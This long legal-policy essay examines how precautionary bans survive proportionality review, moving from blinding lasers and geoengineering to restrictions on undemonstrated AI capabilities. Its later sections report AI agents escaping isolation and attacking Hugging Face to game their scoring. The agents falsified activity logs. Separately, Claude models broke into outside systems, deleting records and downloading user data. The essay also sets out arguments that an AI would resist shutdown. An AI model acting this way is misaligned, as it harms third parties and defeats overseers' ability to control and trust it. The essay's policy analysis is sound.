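States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Their protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It has no end date and no condition for lifting the ban.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer, but not their development, production or possession. Armies may still use other lasers to measure distances or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone, provided they take all feasible precautions to avoid it.

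The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a good precedent for banning a technology early, but a weaker one for banning it on limited evidence of harm. Nobody doubted that a weapon designed to blind people would do so, and states were uncertain only about how far it would spread. With geoengineering, the harm itself is uncertain. Armies also gave up little under the laser ban, because they could keep the lasers they already relied on.

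### What time limits and exceptions do for proportionality

The table compares the terms of the four bans.

| Feature | Driftnets | Geoengineering | Dumping at sea | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Binding on parties | Binding on parties |
| End date | None | None | None, but a review every 25 years for most radioactive waste | None |
| Condition for lifting | Effective conservation measures, under the 1989 resolution | Adequate science and proper consideration of the risks | A two-thirds vote to change the list | None |
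| Research exception | None | Small, controlled studies | None for dumping, but placing research devices in the sea does not count as dumping | None needed, since the protocol does not ban research |
| Permit route | None | None | Yes, for listed materials and emergencies | None |
| Evidence | States should share data | Governments should address gaps in knowledge | Parties must monitor the sea and promote research | No duty |

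Time limits and exceptions matter even when states have agreed to a ban, because a court may later review the law that implements it. A state acting alone can also copy them to make its own ban easier to defend.

An end date reduces the burden that a court weighs at the balancing step, and it requires the ban's supporters to argue for renewal. A review date has a weaker effect, because the ban continues if nobody acts. The length of time also matters, because a review after 25 years is no better than a permanent ban for a geoengineering company whose aircraft will last 20 years.

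A condition for lifting a ban mainly helps the ban meet the test of necessity, because it ties the restriction to the danger. If the banned activity turns out to be safe, the ban loses its justification and should end. But the condition must be achievable. The 1989 driftnet condition required a joint analysis, so a state that opposed the fishing could have delayed the end of a moratorium by refusing to take part. A global system of control for geoengineering also depends on diplomacy, and in 2012 the parties to the biodiversity convention noted that they had no common understanding of where to place such a system.

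A research exception makes a ban less restrictive, and the research it allows can provide evidence for a later decision. It also weakens a company's argument that the state should have allowed small trials, because the state can reply that it did. The reply fails if the conditions are so strict that no useful trial could meet them. The ocean fertilisation decision allowed small studies only in coastal waters, although much of the iron-poor water that interests researchers is in the open ocean.

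A permit system lets the authorities judge each case separately. A state that bans geoengineering but licenses any operator who can show that a flight is harmless avoids the mistake Denmark made with vitamins, and does not have to defend a rule that ignores differences in risk. The burden on the operator is still heavy, since it has to prove its case before it can fly.

A duty to gather evidence, like the one in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, makes it more credible that a ban is temporary. The duty works best when a named body has funding and a deadline for the research. The 2010 geoengineering guidance places no such duty on governments, and the poor response to its requests for reports suggests that voluntary requests achieve little.

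### Temporary bans that become permanent

Critics of moratoria object that a ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. If a state forbids geoengineering until scientists know its effect on the monsoon, but also forbids the flights that would reveal this effect, the condition may never be met. The ban would then be permanent in practice, although its supporters never had to justify a permanent one.

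The driftnet moratorium gives this objection limited support. It lasted well beyond 1992, and the required proof that the harm could be "fully prevented" was nearly impossible to provide. But the ban followed years of driftnet use, and scientists had met in Canada in June 1991 to review data from the North Pacific fishery. The Assembly's members decided to stop the fishing partly because of what those years had shown.

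The objection is stronger for a technology that nobody has used. The European Union, the United States and China have funded research on solar geoengineering, but outdoor experiments have been hard to carry out. Sulyok reports that the organisers of SPICE, a British experiment, cancelled it over a conflict of interest, and that a Harvard University experiment ended after disagreement about how to govern the research. Neither reason was the 2010 guidance, so these cases do not prove that a moratorium stopped the research, but they show that researchers may fail to produce the evidence even when the law allows them to.

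Supporters of a ban can reply that some evidence is too dangerous to collect, for example if only full-scale spraying could show what happens to the monsoon. A state in this position should admit that its ban may last indefinitely and defend it as permanent. If smaller experiments could answer part of the question, the state has much less reason to forbid them. It could allow trials in stages, with each larger trial depending on the results of the one before. This would avoid both a ban that never changes and one that expires suddenly while the danger is still unknown.

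### The freedom to do research

Scientists have a legal right to research freedom that an ordinary company lacks. Under Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, states must respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 4 allows states to limit the Covenant's rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of those rights, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

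The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of experts that monitors the Covenant, explains how these articles apply to science in *General comment No. 25* (2020). It considers that researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and question the ethics of a project. It also accepts limits on this freedom and reads a full proportionality test into Article 4. A state must choose the least restrictive of the means "reasonably capable" of achieving its aim, and the burden on the right should not outweigh the benefits.

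The words "reasonably capable" may make this test harder for a state to pass than the trade tests. At the WTO, a state that insisted on cutting the risk of drought by 95 per cent could reject licensing, which cuts it by only 80 per cent. Under the Covenant, a scientist could argue that licensing was still reasonably capable of preventing droughts. The state would answer that its aim was a 95 per cent cut. The committee has not said which argument would be right.

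The justification a state needs also depends on what it restricts. The committee readily accepts limits on applications of science, such as product safety rules, and on the research process, especially to protect people who take part in experiments. But a limit on the content of research places "a strict burden of justification" on the state. A ban on commercial geoengineering flights would restrict an application. A ban on releasing particles in an outdoor experiment would restrict the research process, and a state could defend it as a way to protect people exposed to the particles. A ban on modelling the effects of the flights would restrict content and would be very hard to justify, because modelling cannot cause physical harm such as drought.

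The committee's version of precaution is quite demanding, because it obliges a state to act against any "unacceptable harm". Harm is unacceptable in any of these cases:

- it threatens human life or health
- it is serious and effectively irreversible
- it is unfair to present or future generations
- those responsible imposed it without properly considering the human rights of the people affected

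A five-year drought would qualify because it threatens lives, even if the rains later returned.

The committee then limits how far precaution can restrict scientific freedom. It says that the principle "should not hinder and prevent scientific progress" and that it applies more broadly to the use of scientific results than to research. A state therefore cannot justify a research ban by citing precaution alone and must also satisfy Article 4. In controversial cases, the committee wants governments to publish the risks and potential benefits so that the public can debate whether the risks are acceptable. It is unclear from this how a judge should rule if the public would accept a risk that falls mainly on another country.

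The committee applies the same test to bans agreed by treaty. The international drug conventions of 1961, 1971 and 1988 restrict substances that they classify as harmful and without medical value. The committee objects that some of these classifications had too little scientific support. Its example is cannabis, which can help treat certain kinds of epilepsy. It treats a prohibition on research into these substances as a limit on the right to science, which must meet Article 4, and it tells states to revise their drug policies regularly. The restrictions on research are also the best example of a ban hindering its own correction, because they made it harder to find the medical uses that would have cast doubt on the classification.

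These limits are weaker in practice than the committee's language suggests. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, describe General Comment 25 as non-binding, so its influence depends on whether states and courts find its reasoning legitimate. The Covenant is binding, but only on its parties. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Individuals can complain to the committee only about states that have accepted a separate protocol, and even then the committee cannot enforce its views and recommendations. A geoengineering researcher would usually do better to bring the argument before a national court, especially in a country whose constitution protects scientific freedom.

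## Whether undemonstrated AI capabilities meet the evidence threshold

A state that wants to ban an AI capability no system has yet demonstrated must first have enough evidence of danger for precaution to apply, as must a state that bans geoengineering flights. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) think there is already enough evidence. They argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

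### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues describe two ways a very capable AI system could become dangerous. People might be unable to control a system more intelligent than they are, and the system might pursue goals that harm them. They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that whatever goal a system has, it can usually achieve that goal better if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and gains resources. A system told to make paper clips would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody had given it a hostile aim.

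They accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists at all, as well as about how likely it is. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The legal argument then has five steps:

1. Precaution has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, so it also covers AI.
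2. Extinction would be serious and irreversible, and so many experts are alarmed that the threat meets the threshold in Principle 15.
3. Precaution obliges states to act, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber made it part of due diligence.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
5. Precaution is part of this duty when a threat is grave but uncertain, so states must regulate the companies that develop AI.

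The last two steps make the argument usable in practice. Human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, whereas an international tribunal with jurisdiction over a state's failure to take precautions against AI would be hard to find. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but they require a state to control what companies do on its territory, even if the victims live abroad.

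The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered the danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, though it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir close to people's homes. These precedents support the view that a threat need not be imminent, but they are less helpful when the threat's existence is disputed, because they involve known dangers such as reservoir flooding.

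Under this duty, a state would have to keep assessing the risk and set up a legal framework, which could include licensing and supervision. Druzin and colleagues do not say which rules states should adopt. Even if their argument succeeds, it therefore establishes a duty to regulate AI, not to ban any capability. At one point they go further and say that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. This resembles Stewart's prohibition version of precaution, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof still lacks enough international support.

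Sources on precaution also answer the objection that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures but does not require a cost-benefit analysis. Under the European Commission's guidance, judging proportionality involves more than an economic calculation, and in *Artegodan* an EU court told authorities to put health and safety before economic interests. Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation often cite, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

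This shows that a state does not have to assign a monetary value to extinction before it acts. But AI may save lives by helping doctors and scientists, so a rule that puts life before money is not enough to show that restricting AI is proportionate. Under the Commission's guidance, a regulator would still have to consider the benefits lost through the restriction.

### Whether precaution covers AI

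The first step of the argument is open to challenge. In a 2007 article, Trouwborst wrote that the precautionary principle in general international law is "restricted to the environment". Druzin and colleagues cite this view only in a footnote. Trouwborst has also distinguished the logic of prevention from the legal principle based on it. People apply the idea that prevention is better than cure in many areas of life, but the legal principle is mainly environmental. A government can likewise be cautious about AI without a customary rule requiring it.

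Druzin and colleagues have some evidence for a wider principle. States have written precaution into treaties on chemicals and modified organisms partly to protect human health, and de Sadeleer calls precaution a "new general principle of international law". In *Artegodan*, the EU court extended the principle to health and consumer safety in all the Union's activities. But these examples rest on particular treaties or on EU law, and most concern substances or organisms that can physically harm people. In the hormone case, the WTO's Appellate Body said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

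Druzin and colleagues also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". This helps explain why states adopted precaution, but it does not extend the principle to every threat to human beings, since precaution would then also apply to wars and bank failures.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI risks, requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party can fulfil this duty by considering such measures and deciding against them, and the provision covers uses of AI, not capabilities.

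Relying on the right to life may avoid this problem. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats, but it says states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats of all kinds, including diseases and traffic accidents. A state could therefore owe its people protection from AI even if Trouwborst is right about precaution. This approach has a disadvantage for Druzin and colleagues, because showing that a threat is "reasonably foreseeable" probably requires better evidence than showing "plausible indications" of one.

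### Whether a "non-zero" risk is enough

Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is "non-zero". On its own, this does not help a state justify precautionary measures. A risk that is merely non-zero is one that nobody can rule out, however far-fetched, and this is what the European courts mean by purely hypothetical.

The article explains how a system could come to resist control and shows that many qualified people take the danger seriously. In the hormone case, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government may act on a respected minority opinion, but it gave little weight to an estimate that did not come from the scientist's own research. Survey answers about extinction have a similar weakness, since they record how worried researchers are, not what they have observed.

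A state would do better to name a particular capability, explain how it could cause harm and cite evidence for each step. This would also help it answer critics who regard the whole subject as speculation.

### The case for waiting

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. On this view, the benefits of progress in AI are certain, while the dangers are neither imminent nor probable. Regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, so they would hold back useful work. National rules might give rogue states an advantage, and an international ban would be very hard to verify. McGinnis would postpone regulation until regulators know more and, in the meantime, have governments subsidise AI that does not threaten humanity, because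 developing it would teach people more about the possible dangers.

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the American think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin similarly argue that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest, reversible risks. They conclude that governments should write targeted rules for specific problems if these occur. They say bans on genetically modified crops raised food prices and caused deaths, although scientists overwhelmingly consider the crops safe. They also object to proposals that have little to do with safety, such as a taxi industry group's 2017 call for New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years to protect drivers' jobs.

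Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, points out that a ban can also prevent people from learning by trial and error. Thierer adds that sweeping controls could create existential risks by depriving society of technologies that reduce existing ones. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favors separate rules for specific applications over general regulation of AI.

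Most of these critics accept precaution in some cases. Castro and McLaughlin think it makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and Thierer thinks it may be needed for uses such as automated policing with facial recognition. Their dispute with Druzin and colleagues is therefore partly about how dangerous advanced AI is. If it is as dangerous as a nuclear reactor, Castro and McLaughlin's reasoning supports precaution.

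Waiting for proof of harm is a good policy when the first failures are small and repairable, but not when the first serious failure could be permanent. A city can write a rule after a delivery robot knocks someone over, but Druzin and colleagues argue that people may have only one chance to keep control of a superior intelligence. They compare the argument for waiting with the one made in the 1991 climate negotiations, where a representative of small island states said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

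McGinnis advises postponing regulation until there is more knowledge, which Principle 15 forbids when the threat is to the environment. If precaution does not extend to AI, a state can follow this advice without breaking that rule. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because research is itself a precautionary measure. A state that funded serious research into AI's dangers would be doing part of what Druzin and colleagues demand. Regulators have dealt with uncertain risks before, as an article in Lawfare replies to those who would ignore catastrophic AI risks because they are uncertain.

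### Four classes of evidence

The word "speculative" covers both dangers with incomplete evidence and dangers with none. A regulator could separate the two by sorting capabilities into four classes. This classification follows from the distinction between plausible and purely hypothetical risks, though no court uses it.

| Class | Evidence | Example from outside AI | Plausible indications? |
|---|---|---|---|
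| Shown in the field | It has happened in the real world | Driftnets entangling seabirds | Yes |
| Partly shown in tests | Part of it has happened under controlled conditions | Antibiotic resistance passing between bacteria in live rats | Usually |
| Inferred from trends or theory | Nobody has seen it, but measurements or a known mechanism point to it | Geoengineering disrupting the monsoon | Depends on the quality of the trend or theory |
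| Merely conceivable | Nobody can rule it out | Geoengineering boiling the oceans | No |

The evidence for an AI capability can differ in kind from the evidence for the harm it might do. For example, a laboratory might show that an AI system can design a new virus, while the claim that someone would release the virus remains an inference. To meet the evidence threshold, a state needs plausible indications of the harm as well as the capability.

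### Breaking into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without further instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI's automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

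In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

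These incidents are limited evidence because the models were instructed to carry out cyberattacks in tests, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards it puts on its public models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. But it also found that they had been reckless and tended to disregard evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

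AI agents have broken into outside systems without permission, so this capability belongs in the first class. The evidence for it goes beyond plausible indications. The break-ins are also a specific problem that has occurred, which meets the critics' condition for regulating.

The evidence is weaker for the worst harm that such break-ins could do. One Claude model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is real damage but much less serious than shutting down a hospital or a power grid. The risk of a disaster on that scale is inferred from smaller incidents, but the inference is fairly direct because hospitals and power companies also depend on flawed software. A state could reasonably treat the risk as plausible before an AI agent attacks a hospital.

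### Automated AI research

AI companies want to build systems that can do AI research by themselves. Some people fear that each generation of AI would then design a better one, too quickly for people to check whether the new systems were safe. Bostrom and others call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that they are good enough at coding to automate a major component of it. Clark also cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, grew more than a thousandfold, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

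The systems are much worse at open-ended research, according to two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents make good progress when success is easy to check, which is less often true of open-ended research.

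Automated AI research therefore belongs in the second class. "Automated" can also mean many different things. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A regulator could use a list like this to define the capability that concerns it. Companies have also set their own thresholds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google lists its two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached" by its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

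There are plausible indications that AI systems will be able to do much more AI research. A government could hardly call the capability purely hypothetical when OpenAI's chief executive expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, though a prediction is weaker evidence than a test. The evidence of harm is weaker, because harm depends on whether progress would become very fast and whether people would fail to keep control. Progress might not become very fast if each improvement were harder to find than the last. The present evidence is enough to oblige a careful state to monitor the capability, if due diligence applies to AI at all, but it does not show that automated research would be disastrous.

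### Losing control of a superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than people. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed some of the behaviour that worries people. The agents organised themselves, divided up the work and looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

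A less dramatic interpretation is that the agents were trying very hard to get a good score. Anthropic likewise found that its models were pursuing the tasks it had given them. This is consistent with Bostrom's theory, which does not assume that AI systems will develop hostile aims of their own. Bostrom predicts that a system pursuing an ordinary goal will acquire resources and avoid interference because doing so is useful, and the agents at OpenAI did something like this.

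The incident is still far from a permanent loss of control. The attack wound down once many of the agents' runs had ended, and the agents depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned. A superintelligence might be able to prevent people from switching it off, but that claim is theoretical. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that the misuse of AI could cause mass deaths, but treats extinction by a rogue AI as a "purely hypothetical threat" and asks what would have to happen to make it realistic.

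Whether an undemonstrated AI capability meets the threshold depends on how precisely a state describes the danger. A temporary loss of control over a group of agents has already happened, so there are plausible indications that it could happen again with more capable ones. A permanent loss of control over a superintelligence belongs in the third class. The evidence for it is stronger than for boiling oceans, because the theory explains how it could happen and tests have shown some of the steps, but weaker than for asteroid strikes, which have happened before.

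Predicting extinction also requires assuming that a system beyond human control would kill everyone. A tribunal could reasonably find "plausible indications" of this danger, because that standard is low and several parts of the theory now have some support. Another tribunal could disagree because experts still dispute whether the threat exists. A European court that required a "real risk" based on the latest scientific data would probably want more evidence.

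### How quickly capabilities change class

In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that, according to an official analysis, was meant to reduce catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, described the threats behind the bill, including "computer models spun out of control", as "speculative fiction". Less than two years later, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

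The critics were partly right. One harm the bill covered was a model acting with little human oversight and causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The incidents of 2026 involved such conduct with little oversight, but far less damage. The behaviour therefore moved from the third class to the first, but the catastrophe was still an inference.

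Any claim that an AI capability is speculative should be dated, because AI systems may acquire the capability later. Castro and McLaughlin wrote in 2019 and McGinnis in 2022, when there was much less to observe. Their judgment that the dangers were remote may have been reasonable then for some capabilities that AI systems now have. A government that repeats their conclusion in 2026 needs to check it against newer evidence.

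Rapid change does not mean that every feared capability will arrive. In the two case studies, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, although the trend in task length might have suggested that they would be good researchers by now. Evidence of danger can also weaken. The newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than the model responsible for the worst incident, and if later models never did so, a restriction based on that behaviour would lose part of its justification.

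A clean test result does not prove that a capability or tendency is absent. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models could behave, partly because it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Before a state classes a danger as merely conceivable, it should therefore ask how thoroughly anyone has looked for the capability.

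The outcome of a legal challenge could depend on when the state obtained its evidence. Norway's better evidence about fortified cornflakes came too late to justify its refusal to allow their sale. A state that banned an AI capability on a guess could lose for the same reason, even if a system demonstrated the capability before the court gave judgment.

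## Which measures against such AI capabilities would survive review

No international court or tribunal has yet ruled on a restriction aimed at an AI capability that no system has demonstrated, so any prediction has to draw on the cases about insecticides, asbestos and sandeels. Suppose a state wants to guard against AI agents that break into other people's computers, AI that automates AI research, and a superintelligence that nobody can control. The evidence for these dangers ranges from good to theoretical, and the state could respond with anything from a duty to test models to a permanent ban on building them.

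The forum depends on the measure and on who complains. An AI company could challenge a European Union rule in the Union's courts, and a foreign investor could claim compensation from a state that closed its data centre. Another state could bring a trade complaint. Selling access to an AI model over the internet is probably a service, so the complaint would probably fall under the WTO's agreement on services rather than the GATT, which covers goods. The services agreement has a similar exception to the GATT's for measures necessary to protect life or health. Its main limits on bans apply only in sectors that a state has agreed to open to foreign suppliers.

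### Duties to test

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. Such a requirement is still unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Of these, only the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

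In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out how a regulator could keep such a duty proportionate. Mougan and Morlock wrote in a personal capacity, but they work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies. The article is therefore a better guide to how the regulator might defend a test than to how a judge would rule on it.

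On one account, a test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in a model's ability, relate to a specific danger and meet scientific standards of measurement. A test that every model passes doesn't adequately detect changes in ability, because it can't show which model is more dangerous.

A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes computing, staff time and intrusion, such as giving outsiders access to sensitive parts of a model. Suppose one test costs €10,000 and another costs €50,000. If they are equally informative and equally intrusive, the expensive one is unnecessary. If the expensive one is more informative, both meet the necessity requirement and the regulator has to choose between them at the balancing step, so balancing matters more here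 than in most trade cases.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing sets of tests:

| Test | What it involves | Burden | What a result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model sees code segments in which the testers have planted flaws | Low | Failure is reassuring, but success is only weak evidence of danger |
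| BountyBench | The model does a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to a security expert's | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | How far the model gets, and where it fails |
| CyberGym | The model works through a larger and more varied set of realistic flaws | Apparently the highest | The most reliable estimate of the three |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all pass the necessity test, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply. The regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the relevant code is unlikely to find one unaided.

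A duty of this kind would probably survive in the EU courts because it treats each model separately, whereas Denmark failed to assess each vitamin separately, and because the burden grows only when cheaper tests leave doubt. A small company's best argument would concern balancing, since testing could become very expensive without some limit. Mougan and colleagues would continue testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, and they give precaution considerable weight in deciding when to stop. But they also want the regulator to take account of a company's size.

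The tests can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A state that requires such tests should also require companies to contain them, because the tests could otherwise cause the harm they are supposed to prevent.

### Bans on particular uses

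Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may still build a system that recognises emotions and sell it to hospitals, so this is a use prohibition rather than a capability prohibition, which would forbid the system itself.

In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, governments prohibited uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. Schwab and colleagues object that enforcement of use prohibitions "waits on harm". But targeting uses also makes a prohibition easier to defend as proportionate, because harmless uses remain legal.

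On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a system without reasonable safeguards if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant modification. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

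The ban restricts more than use, because the rule on safeguards depends partly on what a system can do. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, states in its preamble that companies may still develop the technical capability to generate images. The ban applies when they put a system on the market or into service. It does not cover nude images of people who have explicitly consented, or images that depict no identifiable person.

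The preamble also calls the ban "closely tailored" and proportionate. A court would not have to accept that description, but the ban's exceptions support it. A company would probably challenge the ban in a national court after being fined, and that court could refer the question to the European Court of Justice. The company would struggle to name a milder rule that protected victims equally well. A complete ban on software that can draw realistic naked bodies would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop medical uses.

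Suitability is the ban's weakest point. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, and in the Brazilian tyre case the Appellate Body accepted that some measures take years to work. The objection that the ban is unsuitable would be stronger if most of the sites were still available in 2030.

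A state can ban a harmful use before any system is capable of it. Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI requires governments to consider such bans, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports. A government that publishes its assessment would have useful evidence in court, as Scotland did when it defended its fishing closure.

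But a ban on certain uses of AI does little to stop systems that act without instructions. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule against using AI for such attacks would not have stopped them. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence. A state that fears losing control of AI therefore has good reason to regulate how companies build and test systems as well as how people use them.

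### Temporary withdrawals and waiting periods

A state can also take a model off the market while it investigates. Suppose the United States used export controls to make an AI company withdraw its two most advanced models for three weeks.

A withdrawal this short and narrow is much less restrictive than a ban on a whole class of systems. An American company would normally challenge it in American courts. Another country could bring a trade complaint if its businesses lost access, but the United States would probably rely on the national security exceptions in the WTO agreements. Most such disputes would also end before a panel could rule.

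If the EU ordered a similar withdrawal, the company could challenge the order directly in the General Court. The judges would examine the regulator's evidence and whether it had considered the consequences, as they did in the fipronil case. The court could annul even a short withdrawal if the regulator had no evidence about the particular model or never explained its decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that governments should be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature.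 The European cases suggest that courts would accept such judgments if the regulator had examined the evidence and given reasons.

Amodei also proposes limiting automated AI research by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

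Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

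A waiting period would probably survive review because it contributes something to safety and burdens a company relatively little. Surviving review would not make it adequate, because proportionality review mainly protects people from rules that are too strict. If a state owes a duty of due diligence over AI, its measures could pass this review and still be too weak to fulfil that duty.

### A halt triggered by a test result

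A state could allow companies to train models but order them to stop if a test reveals a dangerous ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods, includes this idea in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have an international body monitor medium-sized training runs. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body could pause a run until it considered the run safe.

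A law that lets the state halt models that show signs of danger does well at the necessity step because it affects only those models. The state also has better evidence when it orders a halt than when it passed the law, since it now has a result from a particular model, where before it may have had only a theory about what AI could do. A European court would probably accept this evidence even if scientists still disagreed about how serious the danger was.

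The trigger needs to be more precise than "worrisome". For example, the law could require a halt if a model breaks into a protected test network in three out of ten attempts without any hint about the network's flaws. A company can prepare for such a rule, and a judge can check whether the regulator followed it. The choice of threshold strongly affects which models are halted. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, a threshold of severely harmful actions in 50 per cent of trials would have stopped only the model responsible, while a 10 per cent threshold would also have stopped the two newer models.

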